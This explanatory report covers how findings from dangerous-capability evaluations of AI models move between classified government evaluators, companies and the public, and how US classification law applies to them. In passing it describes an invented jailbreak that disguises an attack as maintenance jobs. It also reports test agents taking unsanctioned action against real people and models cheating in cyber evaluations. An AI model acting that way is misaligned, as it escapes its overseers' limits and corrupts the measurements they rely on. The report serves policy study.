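# How findings about dangerous AI capabilities move between classified evaluators, AI companies and the public

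## What a capability finding contains and who holds it

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can give serious help with harms such as cyberattacks or biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. AI companies run these tests on their own models. Governments have run them too since about 2024, mostly by agreement with the companies and often before the model's public release. A finding is what a test shows, including the evidence for it. Research on a released model can also produce findings, for example when an outside researcher discovers a way around its safeguards.

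The company needs the finding to repair the model. People who defend networks or watch for disease outbreaks need some of it to prepare, and legislators and voters need some of it to judge whether anyone is acting on the danger. Because an attacker could also use some of it, and because some tests draw on government secrets, part of the work on these findings happens behind a classification boundary, the line between people legally cleared to see certain government information and everyone else. Seeing a classified item requires both a clearance, which is official vetting of the person, and a need to know, which is a work reason to see that particular item. An engineer who could fix the model but has no clearance can't see the item, and neither can a cleared official whose job has nothing to do with the model.

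### How an evaluation runs

Cyber tests show the procedure most clearly. Specialists build a cyber range, which the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) describes as a simulated network of machines, services and weaknesses arranged into a chain of attack steps. They connect the model to software tools so that it can work alone as an agent, and give it a goal such as finding a protected piece of data. They repeat the task because a single success or failure may be chance. On a range named The Last Ones, UK AISI scored models by how many of 32 attack steps they completed, and averaged the newest models' scores over ten runs with budgets of up to 100 million tokens (the small units of text that a model reads and writes). The models kept making progress as the budget grew, so an evaluator who stops early underestimates what a well-funded attacker could do with the same model.

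Evaluators can't test biological and chemical capabilities by rehearsing an attack, so they measure the danger indirectly. A quick method is to put hundreds of questions to the model and score the answers automatically. A high score shows that the model has the knowledge, but not how much it would help a person who also has textbooks and a search engine. Uplift is how much a model adds to what a person could already do without it. Human uplift studies measure it roughly as a drug trial would. One group attempts a task with the model, a comparable group attempts it without, and the researchers compare results. *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 practitioners and identifies methodological problems at every stage of these studies. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is still writing its guidance on measuring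 uplift. It opened a first draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), to public comment on November 24 ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's term for AI).

Evaluators often test a version of the model that the public never gets. A released model usually has safeguards, including training to refuse dangerous requests and classifiers, which are separate filters that block them. If the released model refuses to write attack code, the tester learns something about the safeguards but very little about what the model could do without them. Safeguards do fail, and the best-known way to get past them is a jailbreak, a way of prompting the model that defeats them. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute can switch off the companies' cyber classifiers as a "trusted testing partner", and does so to measure the most a model can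 do.

Results from tests with the safeguards off describe the upper limit of what a model can do, and a reader may easily mistake them for a description of the public product. The testing can also go wrong. In July 2026, during one of these permissive tests, agents with open internet access took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, though UK AISI found no resulting harm. Evaluators assess the strength of the safeguards separately, by looking for jailbreaks. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* describes a benchmark that Anthropic is building with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others to rate a jailbreak by what it lets someone do, since knowing only that one exists is not very informative.

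### The five parts of a finding

A capability finding has five parts that can be released or withheld separately: the fact that a danger exists, how severe it is, how the evaluators elicited the capability (got the model to show it), the hazardous content itself, and the remedy.

In an invented case, evaluators switch off a new model's cyber filters and have it try to break into a copy of a water company's network. In 9 of 20 runs, the model finds a previously unknown flaw in the company's remote-access software, writes an exploit (code that turns a flaw into control of a machine) and reaches the pump controls. Each run costs about $300. The previous model failed all 20 times. The evaluators then try the public version, which refuses until one of them disguises the attack as a series of maintenance jobs.

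| Part | In the invented case | Who needs it | What an attacker gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | The model can break into a water company unaided | Utilities, officials, other AI companies | Encouragement, and a hint of where to look |
| Severity | 9 runs in 20, at $300 each; the older model never succeeded | Anyone deciding how fast to act | A guide to which model to use and what to spend |
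| Elicitation | Filters off, the budget, the maintenance-job jailbreak | The AI company; evaluators who want to repeat the test | A way past the safeguards, until the company closes it |
| Hazardous content | The exploit, the records of successful runs, the test's answer key | The maker of the remote-access software | The attack, ready to use |
| Remedy | A software patch, a better filter, advice to restrict remote access | Every user of the software; the AI company | A pointer to the flaw in networks that have not yet installed the patch |

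In this case, the software maker needs to know about the flaw to fix it, but does not need the jailbreak. The AI company needs the jailbreak, and can probably build a better filter without a working exploit against water companies. Sending the complete finding to both would put dangerous material in more hands without improving safety.

The parts of a finding cannot be fully separated. Saying that a flaw exists and naming the remote-access product already helps attackers find it. A patch has to reach everyone who runs the software, including attackers, and a skilled attacker can compare the old and new versions to see what changed. The problem is harder in biology, where the hazardous content might be a laboratory protocol for making a pathogen more dangerous, and there is no equivalent of a software patch that could protect people within a week.

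An answer key for a biology test may contain the dangerous knowledge outright. Publishing even a harmless key spoils the test, because developers may train later models on it, deliberately or by accident. NIST lists the effect of publishing benchmarks on future testing among its open questions.

Defenders can act on a finding if they know that a capability exists and how severe it is, even without the exploit. On December 1, 2026, UK AISI announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two OpenAI models had solved Zero Energy, the institute's hardest range, in every completed run. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never solved it. Zero Energy simulates a company network with stronger security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. The institute also stated the main condition, that the cyber safeguards were off. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew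 through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reported that the newer model succeeded in 12 of 12 runs and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded by telling organisations to reassess their resilience at once.

Severity figures are also more useful when they show the limits of a capability. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the private testing company Irregular, reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges in a set built on real software and hardware, compared with 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On hard challenges, Astra solved 39% and Sol 17%. Neither model solved any challenge in the top tier.

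### The institutions

In the United States, AI companies deal with the government mainly through a small office in the Commerce Department. It was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until autumn 2026, when it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). This report uses the older name from here on. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, CAISI makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads "unclassified evaluations" of risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It coordinates with the defense, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies.

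That coordination runs through a taskforce, TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), which CAISI chairs. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the taskforce's founding members in November 2024: the Defense Department, including the National Security Agency (NSA); the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories; the Department of Homeland Security, including its cybersecurity agency CISA; and the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026, more than ten agencies were taking part. They assess risks jointly and carry out red-teaming, in which experts attack a system to find its weaknesses.

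Two of the agencies involved know things that CAISI doesn't. The NSA, which intercepts foreign communications and protects government systems, knows how states break into networks. It also decides which models count as covered frontier models under Executive Order 14409, the basis of the secret US testing framework of 2026. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that maintains the nuclear arsenal, can tell whether a model's answer about weapon design is right. Much of the information it would check the answer against is Restricted Data, nuclear information that is secret by statute from the moment it exists.

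UK AISI was founded in 2023 and reported that it had studied more than 30 systems within about two years. It too depends on voluntary cooperation, and its partners include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. In 2024, AISI said one reason for governments to test models themselves is that a state evaluator can build national security information into its tests.

UK AISI is much larger than its US counterpart, CAISI. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts CAISI's allocation at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of UK AISI's budget. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* counts $15 million for 2026, because it includes part of a federal loan, and reports that UK AISI has more than three times as many staff. Transformer also looked at the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published with recent models, and found several vulnerabilities credited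 to UK AISI and none to CAISI. That doesn't show that CAISI found none, because a weakness it reported in a classified setting might never appear in a public document.

The companies hold the model, the records of how customers use it and their own test results, and only they can change a model that runs on their servers. Private evaluators are intermediaries between the companies and everyone else. Irregular tests models for companies and governments, and METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is an independent organisation whose review UK AISI sought after its July incident. The public includes hospital security teams, academics and legislators, but also criminals and foreign intelligence services, so nobody can publish a finding to defenders alone.

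### What the companies agreed to in May 2026

On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, bringing the total to five companies. Its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI continued under updated terms, a spokesperson confirmed in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. The agreements let the government evaluate models before and after release. By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of leading models not yet released, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supplied versions with reduced or no safeguards. The agreements also support testing in classified environments, and experts from across government give feedback through TRAINS.

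NIST describes the resulting product improvements as voluntary. Transformer reports that no one in the federal government or at the companies has any legal duty to listen to CAISI. It adds that later in May the Commerce Department took down, without explanation, the part of its website that described the three new agreements.

### Three crossings and one conflict

Under arrangements like these, findings have to cross from government to company, from company to government, and from either of them to the public.

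When government testers find a weakness, the company can't fix it until someone describes it. If the finding is classified, either the company needs cleared staff with a need to know, or officials must write a sanitized version that leaves out the secret parts. The version that reaches the engineers may omit the detail they need, most likely how the testers elicited the weakness.

A company starts sharing information with the government earlier, when it provides the model and whatever its own tests have shown. The company takes the risk here, because it gives an outside body a model without safeguards and commercially valuable knowledge, and it can't be sure what officials will do with bad news.

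Publishing a finding is the step that no one can reverse, which is a reason to do it in stages. Before UK AISI published its account of the July incident, it notified GitHub, the code-sharing platform where the agents had acted, and worked with it to remove what they had left behind.

The conflict at all three crossings is the same. Secrecy slows attackers, and it also slows repair, the correction of errors and accountability.

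How much secrecy slows attackers depends on which part of a finding is kept secret. An unpatched exploit is worth hiding until the patch is out, and a pathogen protocol perhaps permanently. Hiding the fact that a model has some cyber ability is useful for a much shorter time. UK AISI found in 2026 that leading open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, matched the cyber performance of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. UK AISI cautioned that this does not predict whether open models will repeat the more recent jumps in ability, so the figure is a rough guide. Still, it suggests that defenders who aren't told about an ability for half a year may first learn of it from an attack.

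Capability testing is a young field, so a secret score may be too high or too low, and the outsiders who might notice can't see how the evaluators produced it. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* says that consistent practices for valid and reproducible tests are "only beginning to emerge". UK AISI found that models cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations, and showed separately that raising the limit on computing power changes the measured result.

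Accountability suffers most when every part of a finding is kept secret. In June 2026, Transformer reports, the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. Congress began asking why in August. By November officials had asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office, according to two former officials cited by ABC News. Critics in that account feared that the government might alter or mute findings to suit the industry, while others thought the closer tie could bring the center more prominence and money. Outsiders can't tell who is right without knowing at least what findings exist and how severe they are. Some of CAISI's work still becomes public. In July, for example, UK AISI published a joint assessment with CAISI of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, which trailed the leading closed American models on cyber capability.

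## Which findings a government can classify

The US administration could stop CAISI from publishing its assessments because CAISI is a government office. Classification goes further by limiting who may receive a finding. In nearly every field, officials can classify a finding only if it is the government's own information. Nuclear weapons are the exception because the Atomic Energy Act covers information about them regardless of who produces it. No court has decided how that Act applies to an AI model.

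### The government's own information

President Barack Obama, in *Executive Order 13526* (2009), set the general rules that agencies still follow. An official may classify information only if four conditions hold:

- The official has been given the authority to classify.
- The government owns, controls or produced the information, or someone else produced it for the government.
- It falls into one of eight subject categories.
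- The official can identify or describe the damage to national security that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause.

Information is classified as Confidential if its disclosure could cause damage, Secret if the damage could be serious, and Top Secret if it could be exceptionally grave. An official who has significant doubt about whether to classify something must leave it unclassified, and one who is unsure of the level must choose the lower one.

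AI findings easily fit several of the eight categories. One covers the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems and infrastructure relating to national security, which would probably include a model's ability to break into a water company. Others cover weapons of mass destruction, intelligence methods, and scientific or technological matters relating to national security. The subject of a dangerous capability finding will therefore rarely keep it from being classified. The main limit is the requirement that the finding have a connection to the government.

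The order also forbids officials to classify information in order to hide lawbreaking or mistakes, avoid embarrassment or restrain competition. They may not classify basic scientific research "not clearly related to the national security" either. That limit gives capability testing little protection from classification, since a test of whether a model helps people make pathogens clearly relates to national security.

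Classification normally lasts ten years, and an official can extend it to 25. Ten years is very long for most cyber findings, since open-weight models have recently caught up with closed ones within months. But the official can instead have the classification end on an earlier date, or after an event such as the release of a patch.

Officials can also classify a compilation of unclassified items if it reveals a connection that the separate items don't, and that connection meets the ordinary standards for classification. Suppose a CAISI analyst lists which AI models can break into which remote-access products, and which water companies use those products. Each entry might already be public, but an attacker could learn from the list which model to use against which town. Such a list is hard to sanitize because no single line in it is secret.

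### Who may see a classified finding

Obama's order requires a clearance, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need to know. The executive branch decides who has a need to know, based on whether the person requires the information to help with "a lawful and authorized governmental function". Repairing a commercial AI model isn't obviously a governmental function. An agency could reasonably decide that it becomes one when the model threatens water supplies, but the company's engineers can't make that decision.

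The company usually needs a facility clearance too, which is the government's decision that an organisation can be trusted with classified information. A government agency, or a contractor that already has a clearance, must sponsor the company for work that requires classified access. The government then vets the senior managers and examines any foreign ownership, and it must approve the premises before the company can store classified documents there. Other staff each need an individual clearance, for which normally only US citizens qualify. An AI company can therefore have a facility clearance and a few cleared managers while the people who understand its safeguards have no clearance.

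The order provides two ways to get information to people without clearances. When only a small part of a document is secret, officials should, where practicable, move that part into a classified addendum or write a version at the lowest possible classification level. In an emergency, an agency head may also disclose classified information to people who aren't eligible to see it, in order to respond to an imminent threat to life or defend the homeland. The information stays classified, and the agency must disclose as little as possible to as few people as possible. This exception would probably cover criminals using a model to shut down hospitals, but not a worrying test score.

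An agency that receives classified information may normally share it with other agencies and with "U.S. entities", provided the recipients meet the access conditions. These entities include state governments, public health bodies and private companies that are part of the country's critical infrastructure. The order does not mention AI developers. But the agency that produced the information can mark the document to require others to ask permission before sharing it, which is called originator control. The NSA could use this to give CAISI a finding that CAISI may not pass to the company whose model it concerns without the NSA's permission.

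The United States can share a classified finding with an allied government only if a statute, the order or its directives, or the president authorizes it, or if the originating agency consents. If Britain gives the United States a finding in confidence, the finding becomes foreign government information, and the order presumes that leaking it would damage national security. Foreign government information also includes anything the United States produces under a joint arrangement that requires confidentiality. If UK AISI and CAISI tested a model together on those terms, the confidentiality requirement could itself be a reason to classify the result. The order allows lighter handling of some allied information, including access for uncleared people who have a need to know.

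### Unclassified findings and open research

In 2010, Executive Order 13556 created a category between secret and public called controlled unclassified information. It covers unclassified material that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or allows agencies to protect, such as certain details about weaknesses in infrastructure. Recipients need a lawful government purpose but no clearance, so the category is a practical way to send a sanitized finding to an uncleared engineer. As with classification, information that a company produces for itself and keeps on its own systems doesn't fall into this category just because an agency wants to protect it.

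National Security Decision Directive 189, which President Ronald Reagan issued in 1985, protects the openness of federally funded fundamental research at universities and laboratories, meaning basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish. If national security requires control over such work, the government is supposed to classify it. Otherwise researchers may publish it, subject to existing statutes. The directive probably covers a university group that discovers a jailbreak while working on a federal grant. It doesn't cover an AI company testing its own unreleased model, because its definition of fundamental research excludes proprietary research and product development. The directive is presidential policy, so a later president could withdraw it without Congress's approval.

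### Restricted Data

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines Restricted Data as all data concerning three subjects: the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons; the production of special nuclear material, chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium; and the use of that material to produce energy. The definition doesn't depend on who produced the data, and Obama's order leaves Restricted Data to the Act. Lawyers call this information "born secret" because, unlike an ordinary finding, it is secret without any official having to classify it, and it remains Restricted Data until the government declassifies it.

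The Act can't be read quite as broadly as its definition suggests, because most of nuclear physics would then be secret. Under the Energy Department's rules, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), detailed designs of nuclear explosives are presumed secret, while basic science and general descriptions of how nuclear materials are made are presumed unclassified. For new information, the director of the department's Office of Classification considers whether experts already know it, whether it would help a state or terrorists build a weapon, and whether publishing it would benefit public discussion. The director may not classify the information if there is significant doubt about whether to do so.

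The rules for private work conflict, or nearly conflict. New information that fits the definition is presumed to be Restricted Data until the director decides. But only the secretary or deputy secretary of energy may classify information that a private person generates without a government contract. The decision must be in writing, and the department must then announce it in the Federal Register, though it needn't reveal any details. On one reading, a private weapon design is secret from the moment it is created, and the secretary merely confirms this. On the other, it isn't Restricted Data until the secretary signs. The Act's broad definition supports the first reading, and the department's statement that it "may classify" private information supports the second.

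The written-decision requirement may expire. The Department of Energy's *Zero Based Regulating* (2026) sets expiry dates for many of the department's regulations. The rule was due to take effect on July 13, 2026 unless critical comments led the department to withdraw it. According to PolicyRisk's *DOE Rules Will Self-Destruct Unless Renewed Every Five Years*, the nuclear classification rules would expire after five years unless extended. The Act would still be in force, so private researchers would face the same criminal risk without this procedural protection.

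That risk depends on the speaker's state of mind. Under the U.S. Code's *Communication of Restricted Data*, anyone who discloses such data intending to injure the United States or help a foreign nation can go to prison for life. Someone who only has "reason to believe" that the data will be used that way faces up to ten years. The Code's *Receipt of Restricted Data* also punishes acquiring the data, but only with one of those two intentions. Another section, on disclosure, requires no harmful purpose. Under it, current and former federal employees and contractors, and contractors' employees, can be fined up to $12,500 for knowingly giving Restricted Data to an unauthorized person.

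Restricted Data is also harder to share with allies and harder to release. The U.S. Code's *Control of Information* prohibits exchanging it with other nations except under a special provision of the Act, so the government can't share a nuclear finding with UK AISI as easily as a cyber finding. Its classification also has no automatic expiry date. A December 2025 law, the U.S. Code's *Review of certain documents before declassification and release*, requires the Energy Department to check its national security documents for Restricted Data before releasing or declassifying them.

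### *United States v. The Progressive*

The government has tried to use these powers in court against a private publisher, but the case ended without a final ruling on them. In 1979 *The Progressive*, a small political magazine, planned to publish "The H-Bomb Secret", an article by the freelance writer Howard Morland. Morland had worked from public sources and interviews with scientists and Energy Department employees. The government asked a federal court to stop publication.

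The government's lawyers conceded that some of the information was public. They argued that the article was still dangerous because it explained concepts "never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another", and that the government could restrict public facts if someone combined them in a sufficiently harmful way. The physicist Hans Bethe, who had published on the hydrogen bomb, supported the government and stated that the public literature did not contain the design concepts in the manuscript. The magazine replied that any diligent person could find the material, and that readers needed it to judge whether nuclear secrecy had any value.

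In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), Judge Robert Warren sided with the government. He accepted that the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, since building a hydrogen bomb takes a large industry and skilled scientists, but he thought it might save a medium-sized country time by steering it away from dead ends. He considered wrongly allowing publication the worse mistake because it might contribute to a nuclear war, which would be irreversible. Wrongly silencing the magazine would seriously damage press freedom, but a later court could correct that error.

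This reasoning applies well to some AI findings, especially a protocol for making a pathogen more dangerous. Its weakness is that a judge who compares any restriction on speech with nuclear annihilation will nearly always choose the restriction, however little the article adds to the danger. Warren did find that the article added something specific to the danger, because it contained concepts absent from the public literature, and the case for the ruling depends heavily on that finding.

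The secrecy also affected how the parties could argue. The court held some hearings in private. Morland and the editors refused security clearances because the nondisclosure agreements would have restricted what they could write. Their lawyers accepted clearances and attended the closed hearings, but were forbidden to tell their clients what they had heard. A manager at an AI company who had a clearance would face much the same restriction when talking to an engineer who didn't.

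Other people published similar information while the case was on appeal, and the government dropped the case. The Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit dismissed the appeals on October 1 without ruling on the merits (*United States v. Progressive, Inc*, 1979), and The Progressive ran the article in its November issue. Parker writes in *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)* (2009) that Warren's opinion continues to provide precedent for classification decisions. The precedent is weak, because a trial court's ruling doesn't bind other courts and no higher court reviewed this one.

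### A company's own cyber finding

If an AI company tests its own model and finds that the model can break into water companies' systems, Executive Order 13526 doesn't apply, because the government neither owns the finding nor produced it. The company may tell the software maker, its customers, UK AISI or a newspaper, as far as its contracts and other laws, such as export controls, allow. It may keep the finding to itself unless another law requires a report.

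Once the company gives the finding to CAISI, officials can certainly classify their own analysis of it, but it is less clear whether they can also classify the company's original. The order doesn't define "control", so a government lawyer might argue that having a copy gives the government control of the original. The lawyer might add that the company "produced" the test "for" the government if it ran the test at CAISI's request. The company's lawyer would reply that holding a copy doesn't give the government control of the original. The company has the better argument if it designed the test for its own purposes. If it ran the test to CAISI's specification, the wording of the testing agreement would probably decide the matter. Companies also worry that the government will publish what they supply, although freedom of information law protects some data provided voluntarily.

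Having a federal contract for unrelated work shouldn't change the result. Contractors who originate information they believe needs classification must protect it and send it to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide. But "information" in the order means the government's information, so a company that sells software to the army doesn't give the army power to classify its unrelated research.

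### The same finding from a government team

Now suppose a government team runs the same test on government computers and gets the same result. The government produced this finding, and it fits the category for vulnerabilities and capabilities. But it is classified only if an official decides that disclosure could cause damage and can describe that damage, or if an existing classification guide covers it.

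If the finding is classified, the team may share it with colleagues and company staff who have clearance and a need to know. Everyone else has to wait for a sanitized version, an emergency disclosure or declassification. A cleared employee who is allowed to see the finding may challenge its classification, and the order prohibits retaliation for doing so. Uncleared engineers can't use this procedure, even if they need the finding most, because they don't have access to it.

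The company can still discover the weakness itself and talk about it, because the order covers the government's knowledge and not the company's independent discoveries. A cleared employee who has read the government's report is in a harder position, because restating or paraphrasing classified information produces more classified information. If that employee helps to find the flaw, the company may struggle to show that its discovery was independent. This gives the company a reason to keep its cleared staff away from the repair, even though they are the ones who know what to look for.

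Where the test runs also affects whether the government can classify the finding. If the government team uses the company's servers, the company's ordinary records may contain every prompt and answer, and thus most of the finding. Lawyers could disagree about whether those records are the company's property or a product of the government's work. Testing in a classified environment avoids this question because the government keeps the records.

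### An uncleared employee and a possible weapon design

Suppose an employee without a clearance asks a model physics questions, and the answer looks like part of a nuclear weapon design. The employee can't tell whether it is correct. A government expert could, but confirming it might disclose Restricted Data. For material in the open literature, the Code of Federal Regulations explicitly forbids people with access to Restricted Data from confirming its accuracy or expanding on it.

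The sensible course is to stop, avoid copying the answer, and contact the Energy Department's Office of Classification without putting the answer in an ordinary email. Telling the company's security officer about the problem is unlikely to be a crime, since the employee has no reason to think the officer will harm the United States. Publishing the answer is much riskier. Anyone who intends to release material that may contain Restricted Data must first have the department review it. Until then, the material must be protected at the highest level that might apply, and an employee in an ordinary office has no approved way to do that. The NNSA and Anthropic have worked on a partial solution, a classifier that flags dangerous nuclear conversations.

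If the employer is a federal contractor, the offense that requires no harmful purpose might also apply, since its text isn't limited to Restricted Data from the contract. But prosecutors would have to show that the person knew or had reason to believe that the data was restricted, which is hard if the person couldn't judge the answer.

The most direct legal analysis of this problem is *AI “Born Secret”?*, by the Princeton researchers Zhang and Henderson. They argue that an output with instructions for building a nuclear bomb may well communicate Restricted Data, even if the model assembled it from public sources. A company can filter the output of a closed model, they write, so perhaps only the output is secret. But users of an open-weight model can retrieve the information without any effective filter, so the weights themselves (the numbers that store what the model has learned) might be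 born secret. Publishing the weights could then be an unlawful disclosure that nobody can reverse.

Zhang and Henderson add that a company's public warnings could be used against it. They observe that the judge in *The Progressive* largely inferred the publisher's "reason to believe" from the harmfulness of the article. A company that had predicted nuclear risks from its models would find it harder to deny that it knew about them. If courts accepted this argument, companies would have a reason to warn the public less. But it probably stretches the statute, because a general warning about future models isn't the same as a reason to believe that a particular answer will be used to injure the United States.

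A more basic objection is that if private information becomes Restricted Data only when the secretary of energy signs a decision, an unreviewed AI output isn't yet secret. An incorrect design may not qualify, since the department must also find that its release would cause undue risk. Courts also haven't settled how far the First Amendment protects AI models and their outputs. Zhang and Henderson want the government to publish thresholds and guidance. They argue that private conversations with officials may be enough for a few large companies, but that smaller developers will reach the same capabilities and need a clear procedure.

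### A private evaluator who combines public facts

A private evaluator might combine public sources into a report that is more dangerous than any one of them. If the report is about cyberattacks or biology, the rule on compilations doesn't apply, because that rule, too, covers only the government's information. The evaluator may therefore share the report with anyone. But if an agency commissioned the report, it was produced for the government, and officials can classify it. A company such as Irregular could do very similar work for a government and for an AI developer, and be free to publish only the work it did for the developer.

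Under the Code of Federal Regulations, two unclassified facts about a nuclear subject can be Restricted Data by association if combining them produces a classified statement. A large collection of unclassified facts can be Restricted Data by compilation if its selection, arrangement or completeness adds enough value to justify classification. An evaluator planning to publish a test of a model's nuclear weapon knowledge should have the Energy Department review it first, including the answer key. The evaluator can argue that the facts are already public, but Howard Morland made that argument about his 1979 article on the hydrogen bomb and lost in the only court that ruled on it.

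The main disagreement is over whether a court would rule the same way today and whether the government could use the same approach outside the nuclear field. Around the time of the case, investigators for the House Committee on Government Operations were examining government secrecy over private inventions and cryptography, as well as Restricted Data. Some policymakers have since suggested classifying AI research the way the government classifies nuclear research. Any such law would face the strong constitutional presumption against stopping publication in advance.

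In *The Progressive*, the Federation of American Scientists warned the court that genetic engineering might one day produce knowledge too destructive to publish. Judge Warren distinguished the case from the Pentagon Papers, the secret Vietnam War history that the Supreme Court had allowed newspapers to publish in 1971. He considered the "most vital difference" to be that Congress had passed a specific statute on nuclear information. No equivalent statute makes privately produced biological information secret from the moment it is created, so a government trying to stop an evaluator from publishing a dangerous protocol would have a much weaker case.

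## The secret US testing framework of 2026

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. Its third section gave federal agencies 60 days to build a classified test of AI models' cyber abilities. It also directed them to design a voluntary procedure for companies to let the government examine their most capable models before release. The order did not require the procedure to be secret, but in August the White House decided not to publish it.

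The administration had nearly signed an earlier version in May. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that the White House called off the signing ceremony about three hours beforehand. David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, had reportedly passed on industry fears that a voluntary review would turn into licensing. The signed order allows up to 30 days for the review, down from 90 in a leaked draft.

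### Section 3, clause by clause

Section 3 of *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) puts the Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA in charge. They must consult NIST, CAISI's parent agency, but NIST leads none of the work.

Section 3(a) calls for "a classified benchmarking process" to assess "the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models". A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that evaluators can use to compare models. The agencies must also set the threshold at which a model becomes a covered frontier model. The order does not otherwise define the term, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pointed out in July. The order clearly makes the process classified, but it is less clear whether the resulting threshold must be secret too.

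The director of the NSA decides which models count as covered, after consulting the National Cyber Director (the White House official who coordinates cyber policy), the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. The NSA's expertise in network attacks suits it to the job, but most of its work is secret, and it has its own uses for a model that is good at breaking into networks. Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsors a bill to give the job to civilians, wants AI governance in an agency "where it can be seen and questioned".

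Section 3(a) also contains the only rule on who receives the results. The agencies are to share their assessments with "AI developers and researchers as appropriate". The order does not define what is appropriate or set a deadline, although it gives agencies 30 or 60 days for most of their other tasks. It is also unclear who decides what to share. Senator Ted Budd (2026), a North Carolina Republican, read the order as leaving the choice to the NSA director. But the sentence naming the director refers to "such a determination", which most naturally means the decision that a model is covered. On that reading, the agencies that run the benchmark decide together what to share.

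The rule also omits hospitals, utilities and allied governments, though some of them might get early access to the model itself. The order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so a developer that never receives the results for its own model has no remedy under it.

The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen does not become a covered frontier model for that reason. CAISI's voluntary agreements with the companies extend to biological and chemical weapons, but section 3 provides no designation, review period or early access for defenders in those fields.

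Under section 3(b), a developer may ask the government whether a model under development qualifies as a covered model. The developer may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before it plans to release it to "other trusted partners", and may help the government choose those partners. The partners' early access is meant to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

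The order counts the 30 days back from the release to trusted partners, which may come earlier than the public release that news reports often cite. Suppose a company plans to give a model to banks and utilities on September 1 and to the public on October 1. The government's access could begin on August 2. If testers discover on August 12 that the model can take over water pumps, and officials tell the company right away, it would have almost three weeks to work on a repair before any partner receives the model. But "as appropriate" also lets officials wait until August 31 to tell the company, or not tell it at all. Section 3 doesn't require the company to postpone its release, so it could unknowingly release a model with a weakness that the government had already found.

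The order requires protections for the companies' confidential information and intellectual property during this access, but the Congressional Research Service warned that gathering sensitive model details in federal systems could attract attackers. It also said the framework could leave gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short to find the risks.

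Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", so a company can legally refuse to submit a model. But companies may not feel free to refuse, because in June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend two models. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". That goes further than the evidence about section 3 itself, since no company is known to have suffered for declining a review.

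### The halt on CAISI's publications

The instruction to CAISI to stop publishing its assessments became public on June 9, a week after the order, when the *Wall Street Journal* reported it. Budd wrote to the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser on June 26 to object. He supported the NSA's role and wanted it to work with CAISI. He argued that businesses could use CAISI's published research on security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek to avoid unsafe products. He asked the administration to let CAISI's research be published "to the extent possible".

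Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, wrote to the commerce secretary on August 13, asking what specifically justified blocking CAISI's reports and why CAISI kept losing its leaders (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026; CCP stands for Chinese Communist Party). One leader lasted four days in April, and the next resigned in July after three months.

Khanna also complained, more narrowly, that CAISI had reportedly stopped including results on propaganda and censorship in its evaluations of Chinese models. In its own 2025 AI Action Plan, the administration had told CAISI to research that subject and, "as appropriate", publish evaluations. Officials could therefore stop publishing without breaking the instruction. The executive order also uses "as appropriate" for sharing cyber assessments, and CAISI's experience suggests that this wording guarantees little.

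CAISI has resumed publishing at least in part, but the evidence fits selective publication better than a general return to its earlier practice. In July, NIST's website carried CAISI's joint assessment with UK AISI of the Chinese model Kimi K3, and Khanna quoted its finding that the model's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting to develop exploits. Because Kimi K3 is a foreign model whose weights anyone could download, its assessment doesn't establish that officials have lifted the restriction on assessments of American models. Khanna still wanted an explanation for the block weeks after the assessment appeared.

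### The unpublished procedure

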